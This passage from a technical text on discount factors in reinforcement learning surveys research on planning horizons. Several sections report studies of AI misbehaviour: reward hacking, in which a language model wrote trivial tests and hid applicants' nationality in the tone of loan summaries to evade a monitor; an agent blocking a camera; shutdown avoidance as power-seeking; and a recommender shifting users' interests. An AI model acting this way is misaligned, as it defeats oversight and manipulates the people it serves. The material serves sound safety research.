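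The effect of removing discounting depended on the algorithm. DDQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks, learned effective policies at γ = 1, while high variance hindered PPO. Both algorithms were given the same task, so the difference came from how they learn.

### Rewards from human trainers

People can also train an agent by watching it and giving the rewards themselves. The discount factor then determines how the agent interprets a person's approval. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) asked volunteers to teach a simulated robot to find water on a grid with 30 cells. The volunteers pressed one key to reward the robot and another to punish it. The shortest route took 19 steps, and training ended after the robot reached the water five times or took 300 steps.

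The robot learned to predict the trainer's rewards and used those predictions to plan. It updated the values of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, so its behaviour was almost always close to optimal for the rewards it had learned. Knox and Stone could therefore attribute differences in results between discount factors mainly to the change in objective.

Forty-two trainers were each assigned a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as γ rose, and the difference between 0 and 1 was significant (p = 0.0006). This happened because people tend to give more reward than punishment, so there is often a loop, called a positive circuit, that the robot can repeat for a net gain. The rewards from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one such loop. If a loop gives an average of 0.5 per step, repeating it forever is worth 50 at γ = 0.99. Reaching the water ends the episode and all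 further reward, so a robot that plans far ahead may avoid it.

At γ = 0, the robot considers only the reward for its next action. Loops then have no extra value, and the robot does whatever the trainer approves of in each cell. All previous systems of this kind had used lower discount factors than is usual with programmed rewards, and the problem with loops is a reason to do so.

In a separate analysis, Knox and Stone took reward models from 19 people who had trained an agent to drive a car out of a valley, then trained new agents on those fixed models, changing only the discount factor. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance on the task, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. As γ rose, the agents collected more of the predicted human reward but did worse at reaching the goal.

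Changing γ can also change the rewards that human trainers give. The original trainers had worked with agents at γ = 0, and they might have given different rewards to agents with a higher γ. In the water task, where trainers saw how the robot responded, all the trainers whose robots used γ = 0 gave more reward than punishment, while most of those whose robots used 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward. One trainer whose robot used 0.9 commented that it seemed to respond only to punishment.

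### Letting the rewards continue after the goal

Knox and Stone then repeated the water experiment with one change. When the robot reached the water, it returned to the start, and the learning algorithm treated this as an ordinary move in a task that never ended, so reaching the goal no longer cut off future reward. Success rates were now similar at every discount factor below 1, and the rate of full success was highest at γ = 0.99. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy in a task that never ends, so generous trainers caused fewer problems.

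Agents with higher discount factors also learned more about the goal itself. Among the successfully trained agents, 18 of the 19 at γ = 0.99 could reach the water from all ten cells off the usual route. When an obstacle blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another, compared with only one agent at γ = 0.9, one at γ = 1, and none at lower discount factors. At γ = 0, an agent learns which moves its trainer liked, but nothing it learns favors a new route to the same place.

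This success depended on good planning. Another experiment used a planner that mostly updated cells near the robot, as many algorithms for larger tasks do. Far fewer agents reached the water ten times (p = 0.0001), probably because cells near the robot received positive reward first, which made familiar areas look better than unexplored ones. The never-ending task and the γ of 0.99 were unchanged, so this drop came from the second bracket, the loss from imperfect learning.

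Knox and Stone also tested both planners on both versions of the task, using a grid with a pit closer to the start than the water. In the never-ending version, the stronger planner did better. In the episodic version, the weaker planner reached the water ten times more often than the stronger one (p = 0.0365), perhaps because it was worse at finding the loops with positive total reward. The second bracket can therefore be negative, because when the objective rewards the wrong behaviour, an agent that optimizes it badly may do better at the intended task.

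### The discount missing from policy-gradient code

When an experiment reports a discount factor, the algorithm may not be maximizing the discounted return at that γ. Policy-gradient algorithms improve a policy by adjusting its parameters, often the weights of a neural network. For the discounted return from the start of an episode, the correct direction of change is

E[ Σ γ^t · ψ(s_t, a_t) · Q(s_t, a_t) ]

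where ψ is the change in parameters that makes the chosen action more likely. The discount factor appears twice. Q uses it to discount the rewards that follow an action, and the outer factor γ^t gives less weight to decisions made later in the episode.

Most implementations keep the discount inside Q but leave out the factor γ^t. One practical advantage is that the agent keeps learning from late decisions. With the factor included and γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would have less than 1% of the weight of the first. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined eight algorithms from a popular software library, including PPO and TD3, and found that all eight left out the factor. Only one of the papers that introduced these algorithms mentioned the omission.

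The resulting update does not, in general, maximize the discounted return at another γ either. Nota and Thomas prove that it need not be the gradient of any objective. In their example, an agent makes two choices in a row and receives a reward of 1 only if both are right. Let p and q be its probabilities of getting the first and second choices right, each controlled by its own parameter. The update for the first parameter is γp′q, and the update for the second is pq′, where p′ and q′ are the derivatives of p and q with respect to their own parameters.

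If these two updates were the slopes of a single objective, the first would change with the second parameter at the same rate as the second changes with the first parameter. The rates are γp′q′ and p′q′, which differ whenever γ is below 1, so no such objective exists. In this example the updates still make both correct choices more likely, so the missing factor does no practical harm. It can do harm when one parameter controls behaviour in several states, as the weights of a neural network do.

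In another example, an agent must use the same probability of choosing action A over action B in every state. Always choosing A gives rewards of 1, −2 and 100, while always choosing B gives −1, 2 and −100. With γ = 0, the correct gradient counts only the first reward and favours A. Without the outer factor, the update also counts the second decision, where B looks better by 4 points, which outweighs A's 2-point advantage in the first. The agent therefore moves towards always choosing B, which has the lowest possible return both with and without discounting.

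The same thing can happen at γ = 0.99, for example when the second decision comes 100 steps after the first and the reward of 100 or −100 comes another 1,000 steps later. Under the discounted objective, the second decision has 37% of the weight of the first, so A is still better. Without the outer factor, the two decisions have equal weight, and the agent again learns to choose B.

*Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) traces the problem to the policy's effect on which states the agent visits. Without γ^t, the update includes the effect of a policy change on the values of states, but only part of its effect on the chance of reaching them. Nota and Thomas show that this error is multiplied by 1−γ, so at γ = 1 the update is the true undiscounted gradient. Lowering γ in code that omits γ^t therefore changes both the agent's patience and how far the update may depart from a true gradient.

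The proof covers updates that use exact values and the agent's current policy. It does not directly cover PPO's modified objective or algorithms such as TD3 that learn from stored experience. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that methods without the outer factor work well in practice and leave open why they do. Still, a result from this code at γ = 0.99 isn't direct evidence about the optimal policy at 0.99.

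### Experiments that can tell the two effects apart

For a small task like the windy cliff, an experimenter can calculate the first bracket by planning exactly at each γ. The second comes from training agents at the same discount factors and comparing each with the planned policy for its own γ. An experimenter can also keep the reward and γ fixed and change the learning algorithm, as Knox and Stone did with their two planners, so that any difference in performance comes from learning.

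Exact planning is usually infeasible in larger tasks, but the experimenter can still evaluate every trained policy at every discount factor in the comparison. If the policy trained at γ = 0.9 gets a higher discounted return at γ = 0.99 than the policy trained at 0.99, then training at 0.99 must have failed to find an optimal policy. If each policy gets the highest return at the discount factor it was trained with, the differences between the policies are consistent with a change of objective, although all of them may still be far from optimal.

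More data also helps to separate the effects. If the algorithm can eventually find the optimal policy, the performance lost to imperfect learning should shrink as training continues, while the performance lost to the wrong objective remains. In tasks with known values, the experimenter can also add the value-dependent term from the earlier section to keep the optimal policy the same at every training discount. Differences between the final policies then come from learning alone.

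## Short horizons chosen to change behaviour

Trainers often lower the discount factor to make learning easier and accept any change in behaviour as a side effect. But sometimes they lower it to change behaviour, for example to make a language model give shorter answers or to stop an agent from learning long plans that nobody can check.

### Shorter answers from reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The episode ends when the model stops writing, and a program called the verifier then gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without discounting, the expected return is the chance of a right answer, so a right answer is worth the same after 1,000 tokens as after 100.

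Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, make long reasoning less valuable. A response with K reasoning tokens earns

γ^K · (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + formatting reward

The formatting reward, given for laying out the reasoning and the answer correctly, keeps its full weight. Tokens outside the reasoning don't count towards K. When the researchers discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out tags that the verifier needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

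γ^K multiplies the reward for the whole response, so every token's update includes the full discount from the start. This avoids the missing factor γ^t described in the previous section.

The usual discount factor in this kind of training appears to be 1. Ayoub and colleagues use γ = 1 as their baseline, and GRPO, the algorithm they train with, normally gives every token in a response the same credit for the final result. They note that verl, a popular software library, allows a lower γ but also applies it to the formatting reward. Most developers of commercial models do not publish this setting, so they may use a different value.

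### Accuracy first, then length

Let p be the chance of a right answer and L the average length of the right answers. Ayoub and colleagues show that when γ is close to 1, the expected discounted reward for correctness is approximately

p · [1 − (1−γ)(L − 1)]

As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks to zero but any difference in accuracy, p, remains, so length matters only between equally accurate policies. The researchers prove that, in a finite set of policies, every Blackwell-optimal policy (one that is optimal at every γ close enough to 1) has the highest accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest right answers.

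They describe this as minimizing the average length of responses, but L covers only right answers. A wrong answer gets no reward at any length, so the theorem doesn't limit how long it can be. They also treat a small fixed penalty per token as equivalent to discounting, but that penalty applies to wrong answers too. It therefore encourages the model to give up quickly on questions it will probably get wrong.

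How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the alternatives. Suppose a model can follow one of three policies, each with answers of a fixed length:

| Policy | Accuracy | Tokens | Value at γ = 0.999 | Value at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 200 | 0.655 | 0.784 |
| B | 80% | 170 | 0.675 | 0.787 |
| C | 78% | 100 | 0.706 | 0.772 |

B is better than A at every γ between 0 and 1. But B is better than C only when 0.80γ¹⁷⁰ > 0.78γ¹⁰⁰, which requires γ above about 0.9996. At that threshold, the effective horizon is about 2,800 tokens, more than 16 times the length of B's answers. A trainer who chose 0.999 would lose two percentage points of accuracy, even if training worked perfectly.

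Nobody can calculate this threshold for a real language model. Ayoub and colleagues adapt Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound by assuming that the deployed model always picks its most likely token, which keeps the set of policies finite. But the states include every text the model could write, so the bound is far too close to 1 to be useful. In practice, they lower γ until training accuracy begins to fall.

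### Measured lengths and accuracies

The main experiments compare training with and without discounting on several mathematics tests. Accuracy is the share of problems the model gets right on its first attempt.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
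| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.46% | 29.85% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 13% to 22% shorter for the two smaller models and 33% to 43% shorter for Phi-4. A fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, gave responses 14% to 22% shorter on the four tests used for Phi-4. Its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on three of them and rose from 50% to 59.5% on AMC 2023.

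The accuracies are similar partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose the discount factor. They tried several values, kept only those that matched or beat the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and of these reported the one that gave the shortest responses. Where necessary, they also adjusted the number of responses generated in training so that both methods learned from a similar number of tokens. The results therefore show that a suitable γ exists for these models, but a trainer would still have to search for it.

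The higher scores on AMC and AIME are weak evidence that shorter reasoning improves accuracy. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4 gained fewer than two correct answers there on average.

In a separate experiment on GSM8K with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ reliably shortened responses, but lowering it too far reduced accuracy. To keep the model from abruptly learning to stop early, Ayoub and colleagues penalized large differences between the model and a recent copy of it.

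### Keeping options open

A short horizon also changes how much an agent gains by keeping its options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure this by averaging over many possible reward functions. Their measure of a state's power is

POWER(s, γ) = [(1−γ)/γ] · average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in state s and V\*(s) is the optimal value there. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent gets for already being in the state, and the factor in front puts the result on a per-step scale. A state has high power if an agent there could do well under many different reward functions. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

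The best action can depend on the discount factor γ. Suppose an agent must go left or right. Going left leads to a room with two exits, each to a place where the agent stays forever. Going right leads to a room whose only exit is a corridor that takes one step to cross and opens onto five such places. The reward in each location is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

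The best of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), so the left room has a power of 2/3 at every γ. From the right room, the agent earns 1/2 on average in the corridor and then 5/6 per step in the best of the five places. The right room's power is therefore

(1−γ) · 1/2 + γ · 5/6 = 1/2 + γ/3

Going left seeks more power than going right when γ is below 0.5, and less when γ is above 0.5. If the corridor took five steps to cross, the threshold would be about 0.87.

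The share of reward functions that make each action optimal also changes with γ. At γ = 0, only the reward in the next room matters, so each action is optimal for half of the reward functions. At γ = 0.2, going right is optimal for about 48% of them, because its extra options are farther away. As γ approaches 1, only the final place matters. The best of the seven final places is on the right with probability 5/7, so going right is optimal for about 71% of reward functions.

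Lowering γ does not always change which action seeks more power. In an example from Turner and colleagues, at every γ, a dead end has a power of 1/2 and a state where the agent can stay or move permanently to a neighbouring state has a power of 2/3. If the dead end represents shutdown, avoiding it therefore seeks more power at every γ.

These results concern optimal policies, and trained networks may be far from optimal. Turner and colleagues leave learned policies to later work and make no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale. Power also depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they all reward only the dead end, the dead end has the most power. A trainer who knows the actual reward function can calculate its optimal policy without averaging over others.

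### One step at a time, with approval

Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour that the trainer did not want. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, as when it first disables a sensor and then exploits the missing readings. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this using Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which gives an action no credit for later rewards.

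A MONA agent chooses each action to maximize

immediate reward + approval

which amounts to training at γ = 0. Approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a program or another model, but should not base approval on what happens after the action. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer approves of each step in advance.

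If the overseer's approval equals the optimal value of the next state, MONA is the same as the method described earlier, which adds that value to the reward and sets γ to 0, so the optimal policies stay the same. But Farquhar and colleagues also want to restrict the agent to plans that make sense to the overseer, so they accept approval that differs from the optimal value.

Farquhar and colleagues let the agent look further ahead by counting rewards for a fixed number of steps. Raising γ instead would give some weight to every later step of a hack.

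### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes ten tests for a programming problem in one step and code to pass them in the next. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they cover the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to make the tests trivial. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged.

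MONA used the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for the code's later success. Over ten random seeds, it earned less training reward but did better on separate, more thorough tests. The starting point was somewhat artificial, because Farquhar and colleagues had told the model it was a bad programmer. Otherwise, it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it.

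In the second experiment, an agent summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The artificial data gave a strong reason to cheat, because nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average without using nationality is

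0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4

The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries. The agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by writing more negatively about English applicants, whose applications were always supposed to be rejected. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed close to 0.4.

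The monitor contributed little to this result. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed its reward, so it encouraged mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in the tone of its summaries. The improvement in this task therefore probably came from no longer rewarding the summary for the later decision, rather than from the approval itself.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push only one box into the hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends if a camera sees a box go in. The agent can push in both boxes if it first blocks the camera with one of them. The reward for the second box offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50.

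Farquhar and colleagues computed policies at different horizons, adding approval based on a policy that behaves as intended. With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box, as intended, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. Accurate approval is a favourable case, because real overseers would rarely have a complete correct policy to calculate approval from.

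They also trained neural networks on this task with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the released data. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA with accurate approval ended with 0.0% hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. In another run, MONA training started from a policy that always hacked and replaced the hack with the intended behaviour.

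### The cost of relying on approval

A MONA agent will usually earn less reward than an ordinary agent, because it can't use strategies whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a mistake but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. For this reason, they do not recommend MONA for current systems, whose hacks people can usually detect and fix. They see it as preparation for systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

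MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected output. It could try to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. Shortening the steps makes each one easier to check but requires more approvals.

An agent with a short horizon can still carry out a multi-step hack, because it can take the first step for some other reason and then exploit the result. Performance can also get worse as the horizon grows. In a three-step example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, but one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

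The method also fails if approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the copy responded to tone. Each update still covered only one step, but the reward for that step now included the result of the next step.

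Heath tested a more practical case, approval from a learned model, on Camera Dropbox. He trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best run showed no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour. Heath attributes this to too little training, since his runs lasted at most 3,072 steps and the original runs lasted about a million. An agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to learn the hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

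### Long-term incentives at a discount factor of zero

Setting γ to 0 in the learning algorithm does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows this with a small task in which an agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
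|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next reward by 1, so it is optimal when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0 the agent should always defect, although this earns −0.5 per step in the long run, compared with 0 for always cooperating.

A basic policy-gradient algorithm with γ = 0 learned to defect, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Agents that cooperated tended to score higher, so population-based training copied them, and cooperation often spread. This happened more with larger populations and more frequent copying. The reward function and the γ inside each agent's learning algorithm were unchanged.

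Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop compared agents after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward tends to be higher. When the outer loop was a policy-gradient algorithm instead, cooperation appeared only if that loop added up rewards over more than one step.

Q-learning could fail without any outer loop. With γ = 0 and 10% random exploration, three of five runs settled at about 80% to 90% cooperation. The agent could not observe its previous action, so it learned one average value for cooperating and one for defecting. Cooperating yielded a reward of about 0 while the agent mostly cooperated, and defecting yielded about −0.5 while it mostly defected. Cooperation could therefore look as good as defection, although defecting gives 0.5 more reward after either previous action. An agent that observed its previous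 action could learn a separate value for each case, which would remove this source of error.

The outer-loop result matters for MONA because developers also select among trained models. If a developer trains many MONA agents, keeps those with the best final outcomes and trains them further, this selection could favour multi-step hacks even though each agent learns one step at a time. The published MONA experiments don't test this. Farquhar and colleagues say they chose settings that worked for both methods and did not tune them towards a particular result.

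Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next agent in that copy, so cooperating no longer improves an agent's own score. This brought cooperation close to the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten agents and copying after every step.

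Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommendation service, where showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The recommender was meant only to predict what users would click, but it could also score higher by making users more predictable.

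## Measuring and limiting a task's sensitivity to these settings

People who train agents on a published environment and reward function may choose a different discount factor from the designer's, cut episodes at a different length or handle the cutoff differently. The agent may then behave in a way the designer never saw. The designer can work out beforehand how much these settings can change before the optimal policy changes, and can build some of them into the environment.

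### A test for small changes

The simplest check uses the discount factor γ, the size of the largest reward R_max, and the action gap Δ. A state's gap is the difference in Q\* between its best and next-best actions, and Δ is the smallest gap in any state.

As in the planning bound described earlier, changing γ to γ′ can move a policy's value by at most R_max times the change in the effective horizon:

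R_max · |γ′ − γ| / [(1−γ)(1−γ′)]

The same limit holds for the optimal values and for Q\*, because each is a maximum over policies and no policy's value changes by more than the limit. At worst, the best action's value falls by this much and the next-best action's value rises by this much, so the optimal policy stays the same if Δ is more than twice the limit.

The optimal policy therefore stays optimal as long as the effective horizon changes by less than Δ/(2R_max) steps. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and Δ = 0.5, this limit is 0.25 steps. The effective horizon can then rise from 10 to just under 10.25, so γ can rise by just under about 0.0024.

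If no reward is negative, raising γ can only raise values, so both actions' values move in the same direction and Δ only has to exceed the limit itself. The safe change is then half a step. A designer whose estimates of Q\* may be off by up to ε should first subtract 2ε from the measured gap.

A similar test works for a fixed horizon without discounting. Each extra step changes any optimal value by at most R_max, so the gap has to exceed 2R_max times the number of steps added or removed.

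### Why the test says little about larger changes

In the running example at γ = 0.9, the gap at home is 0.77 and the largest reward is 3. The test guarantees that leaving home is optimal for γ between about 0.8987 and 0.9013, but leaving is optimal from 0.803 to 1. The test for fixed horizons is even more conservative. With eight steps left the gap is 1, and the test would need a gap of more than 6 to guarantee that leaving is still optimal with nine, although it is optimal for every longer horizon.

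No task can pass the test for a change that doubles the effective horizon, such as raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995, because the gap would have to exceed 2R_max/(1−γ), the largest possible difference between any two values. In most tasks the gap is far smaller. If the agent can undo some wrong action in one step, that mistake lowers its return by at most 4R_max, so the test allows the effective horizon to change by less than two steps. Starting from γ = 0.99, the test can't certify a discount factor above about 0.9902.

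No other formula based on the same three numbers could do much better, because in some tasks the better option does switch that quickly as γ changes. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 for six steps, 0.65 on the seventh and −1 forever after, and the other gives the negative of each reward. At γ = 0.9 the first option's discounted return is higher by about 0.5, but raising γ by about 0.0033 is enough to make the second better.

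Few real tasks are like this. Two actions in the same state usually lead to similar futures, so changing γ shifts both values by similar amounts and the gap between them hardly changes. Failing the test is therefore not evidence that the policy will switch.

A designer can cover a wider range by solving the task again at the edge of the safe range, measuring the new gap and repeating. In the running example, getting from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 this way would take more than 300 rounds. If there were a switching point on the way, the steps would shrink towards zero as γ approached it.

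### Listing every switching point

For a small task with known transition probabilities, it is better to calculate the switching points directly. Smallwood's 1966 procedure maps the regions in which each policy is optimal, and Hordijk and colleagues cover the entire range of γ with linear programming. The idea behind such a sweep is as follows:

1. Start at γ = 0 with the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state, using values of γ just above 0 to break ties.
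2. For every action the policy does not take, write the loss from taking it once, V^π(s) − Q^π(s, a), as a function of γ.
3. Find the lowest γ above the current one at which some loss reaches zero and then turns negative. This is a switching point, and the policy changes to that action.
4. Repeat until no loss turns negative before γ = 1.

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, also uses the losses in step 2 to check whether a solution is optimal. Letting γ vary makes the program parametric. The list of switching points is finite because each loss is a ratio of polynomials in γ. If several losses reach zero at the same γ, the sweep may have to try more than one change before it continues.

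In the running example, the sweep starts with the policy of staying at home. The loss from leaving is (1 − 3γ⁵)/(1−γ), which turns negative at γ = 0.803. After the switch, the loss from staying one more step is 3γ⁵ − 1, which remains positive as γ increases, so the sweep is finished. In the taxi problem with three towns, the sweep changes policy at the three switching points given earlier. If a loss reaches zero without turning negative, as in the three-action task at γ = 0.75, the sweep records a tie and keeps the current policy.

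Grand-Clément and Petrik say that the simplex version always finishes, but in early 2023 they knew of no available implementation. The polynomials can have degree as high as the number of states, so finding their roots accurately becomes difficult well before a task is large by reinforcement learning standards.

The effect of changing a fixed horizon is easier to measure, because backward induction finds the best action for every number of steps left. A single pass up to the longest horizon of interest shows every change in the best action.

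### Sweeps in larger tasks

When exact calculation is impossible, the designer can train agents at several combinations of γ and episode length and compare what they do. A sensible way to space the discount factors is by effective horizon, for example 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps. The designer needs to test the two settings in combination because short episodes can hide the effect of a high γ.

The comparison needs a measure that doesn't depend on the training settings, such as the share of trips completed without a collision, and every agent needs to be tested for the same length of time. Discounted returns are unsuitable because their scale changes with γ.

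Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, ran a sweep of this kind over γ. Their agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The outside measure is the number of steps, out of 200 in an episode, when the agent isn't hungry. They trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 different reward functions at γ = 0.5, 0.8 and 0.99, with ten agents for each combination, and ranked the reward functions by this measure.

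The rankings were almost unrelated. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between γ = 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. A tau of 0.07 means that two reward functions picked at random were ranked in the same order at both discount factors about 54% of the time, ignoring ties.

One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further trials, Booth and colleagues found an average score between 5,000 and 20,000 for γ = 0.99 and between 87,000 and 102,000 for γ = 0.8, out of a possible 400,000 for the whole of training. A change in the best behaviour can hardly explain this difference. All episodes have the same length, so adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. The agent then gets 1.1 when it is neither hungry nor thirsty and 0 otherwise.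 At both discount factors, it should drink when thirsty and otherwise go and eat. Slow learning is a more likely cause. An agent that rarely eats gets −1 at almost every step, so its value estimates have to fall towards −100 at γ = 0.99 but only towards −5 at γ = 0.8.

The low correlations therefore don't show that the optimal policy kept changing. The scores covered all of training, so faster learning also raised them, and the experiment used a single gridworld. The correlations still suggest that a reward function tuned at one γ may not work as well at another.

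The outside measure can also be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes and revises reward functions. It judges the trained agents by a reference reward supplied with each task. On simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling. Two of the paper's authors rated the behaviour and found all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. A sweep judged by such a measure could give stable scores even if the behaviour changed completely.

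*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a more direct check that compares a person's preferences between sets of trajectories with those a reward function implies. To sweep γ, the designer would keep the person's preferences fixed and recalculate the implied ones at each value. The paper warns that the result is unreliable if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they actually want.

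### How rewards are tuned and reported

Most designers seem to tune rewards by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. They also asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the food and water task. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded one that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, but they held γ fixed in that comparison, so it measures overfitting to the algorithm and not to the discount factor.

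Of the 30 submitted reward functions, 25 had the right optimal policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were as far apart as possible. One participant gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither, and −0.05 for being both. Staying at the water earns about 0.45 per step. By a rough calculation, going back and forth between food and water earns about 0.6 per step if they are three steps apart, but less than 0.4 if they are nine apart. Raising γ would not help in the second case, because staying at the water is better even in the long run.

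Published papers often leave out settings that someone else would need to repeat the work. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined ten papers on driving. Only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step length. For the other nine, they had to write to the papers' authors, and in one case the first author could only say that γ was probably 0.99. Ten papers from one field are a small sample, and all date from 2021 or earlier.

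The length of a time step matters because γ applies per step. The details that Knox and colleagues collected make it possible to convert effective horizons into seconds:

| Driving task | Time step | γ | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, following turn commands | 0.1 s | 0.9 | 1 s |
| Racing in a video game | 0.033 s | 0.99 | 3.3 s |
| City driving with traffic lights | 0.1 s | 0.99 | 10 s |
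| Crossing an intersection | 0.2 s | 0.99 | 20 s |
| City driving, one decision every four frames | 0.4 s | 0.99 | 40 s |
| Choosing lanes in traffic | 2 s | 0.99 | 200 s |

Five of these papers used the same γ, but their effective horizons differ by a factor of 60. In the first row, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 100, but a collision five seconds ahead counts for only about 0.5. At γ = 0.99 with the same time step, it would count for about 61.

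The handling of time limits was even less clear. Knox and colleagues rarely knew whether a paper's algorithm treated running out of time as a real ending. They suspect that most of the limits existed only to make training practical and that most algorithms handled them correctly. One paper discarded every episode that reached the limit, which made its value estimates somewhat optimistic.

### Building the discount into the task

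*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) makes the discount part of the published task by giving each transition its own discount factor, γ(s, a, s′). The weight of a later reward is the product of the discounts on the transitions before it. A discount of 0 ends the episode because no later reward counts, even if the agent moves on to a new starting state. If the discount can also depend on time, as Chen and Allen allow, setting it to 0 after step H gives a fixed horizon.

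White's taxi example shows how much a single discount can matter. The taxi collects a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid and takes them to a destination. Each move gives a reward of −1, and turning adds a penalty that doubles with a passenger on board. With a discount of 0.1 on the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, the optimal taxi arrives at the pickup facing a convenient direction for the rest of the trip, for a total reward of −7.7. With a discount of 0 on the pickup, it saves turns beforehand but makes more heavily penalized ones afterwards, for a total of −8. White also tried applying the zero discount to the state in which the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger inside. The taxi then kept driving away and coming back without delivering anyone, because each return to that state discounted all later penalties to zero.

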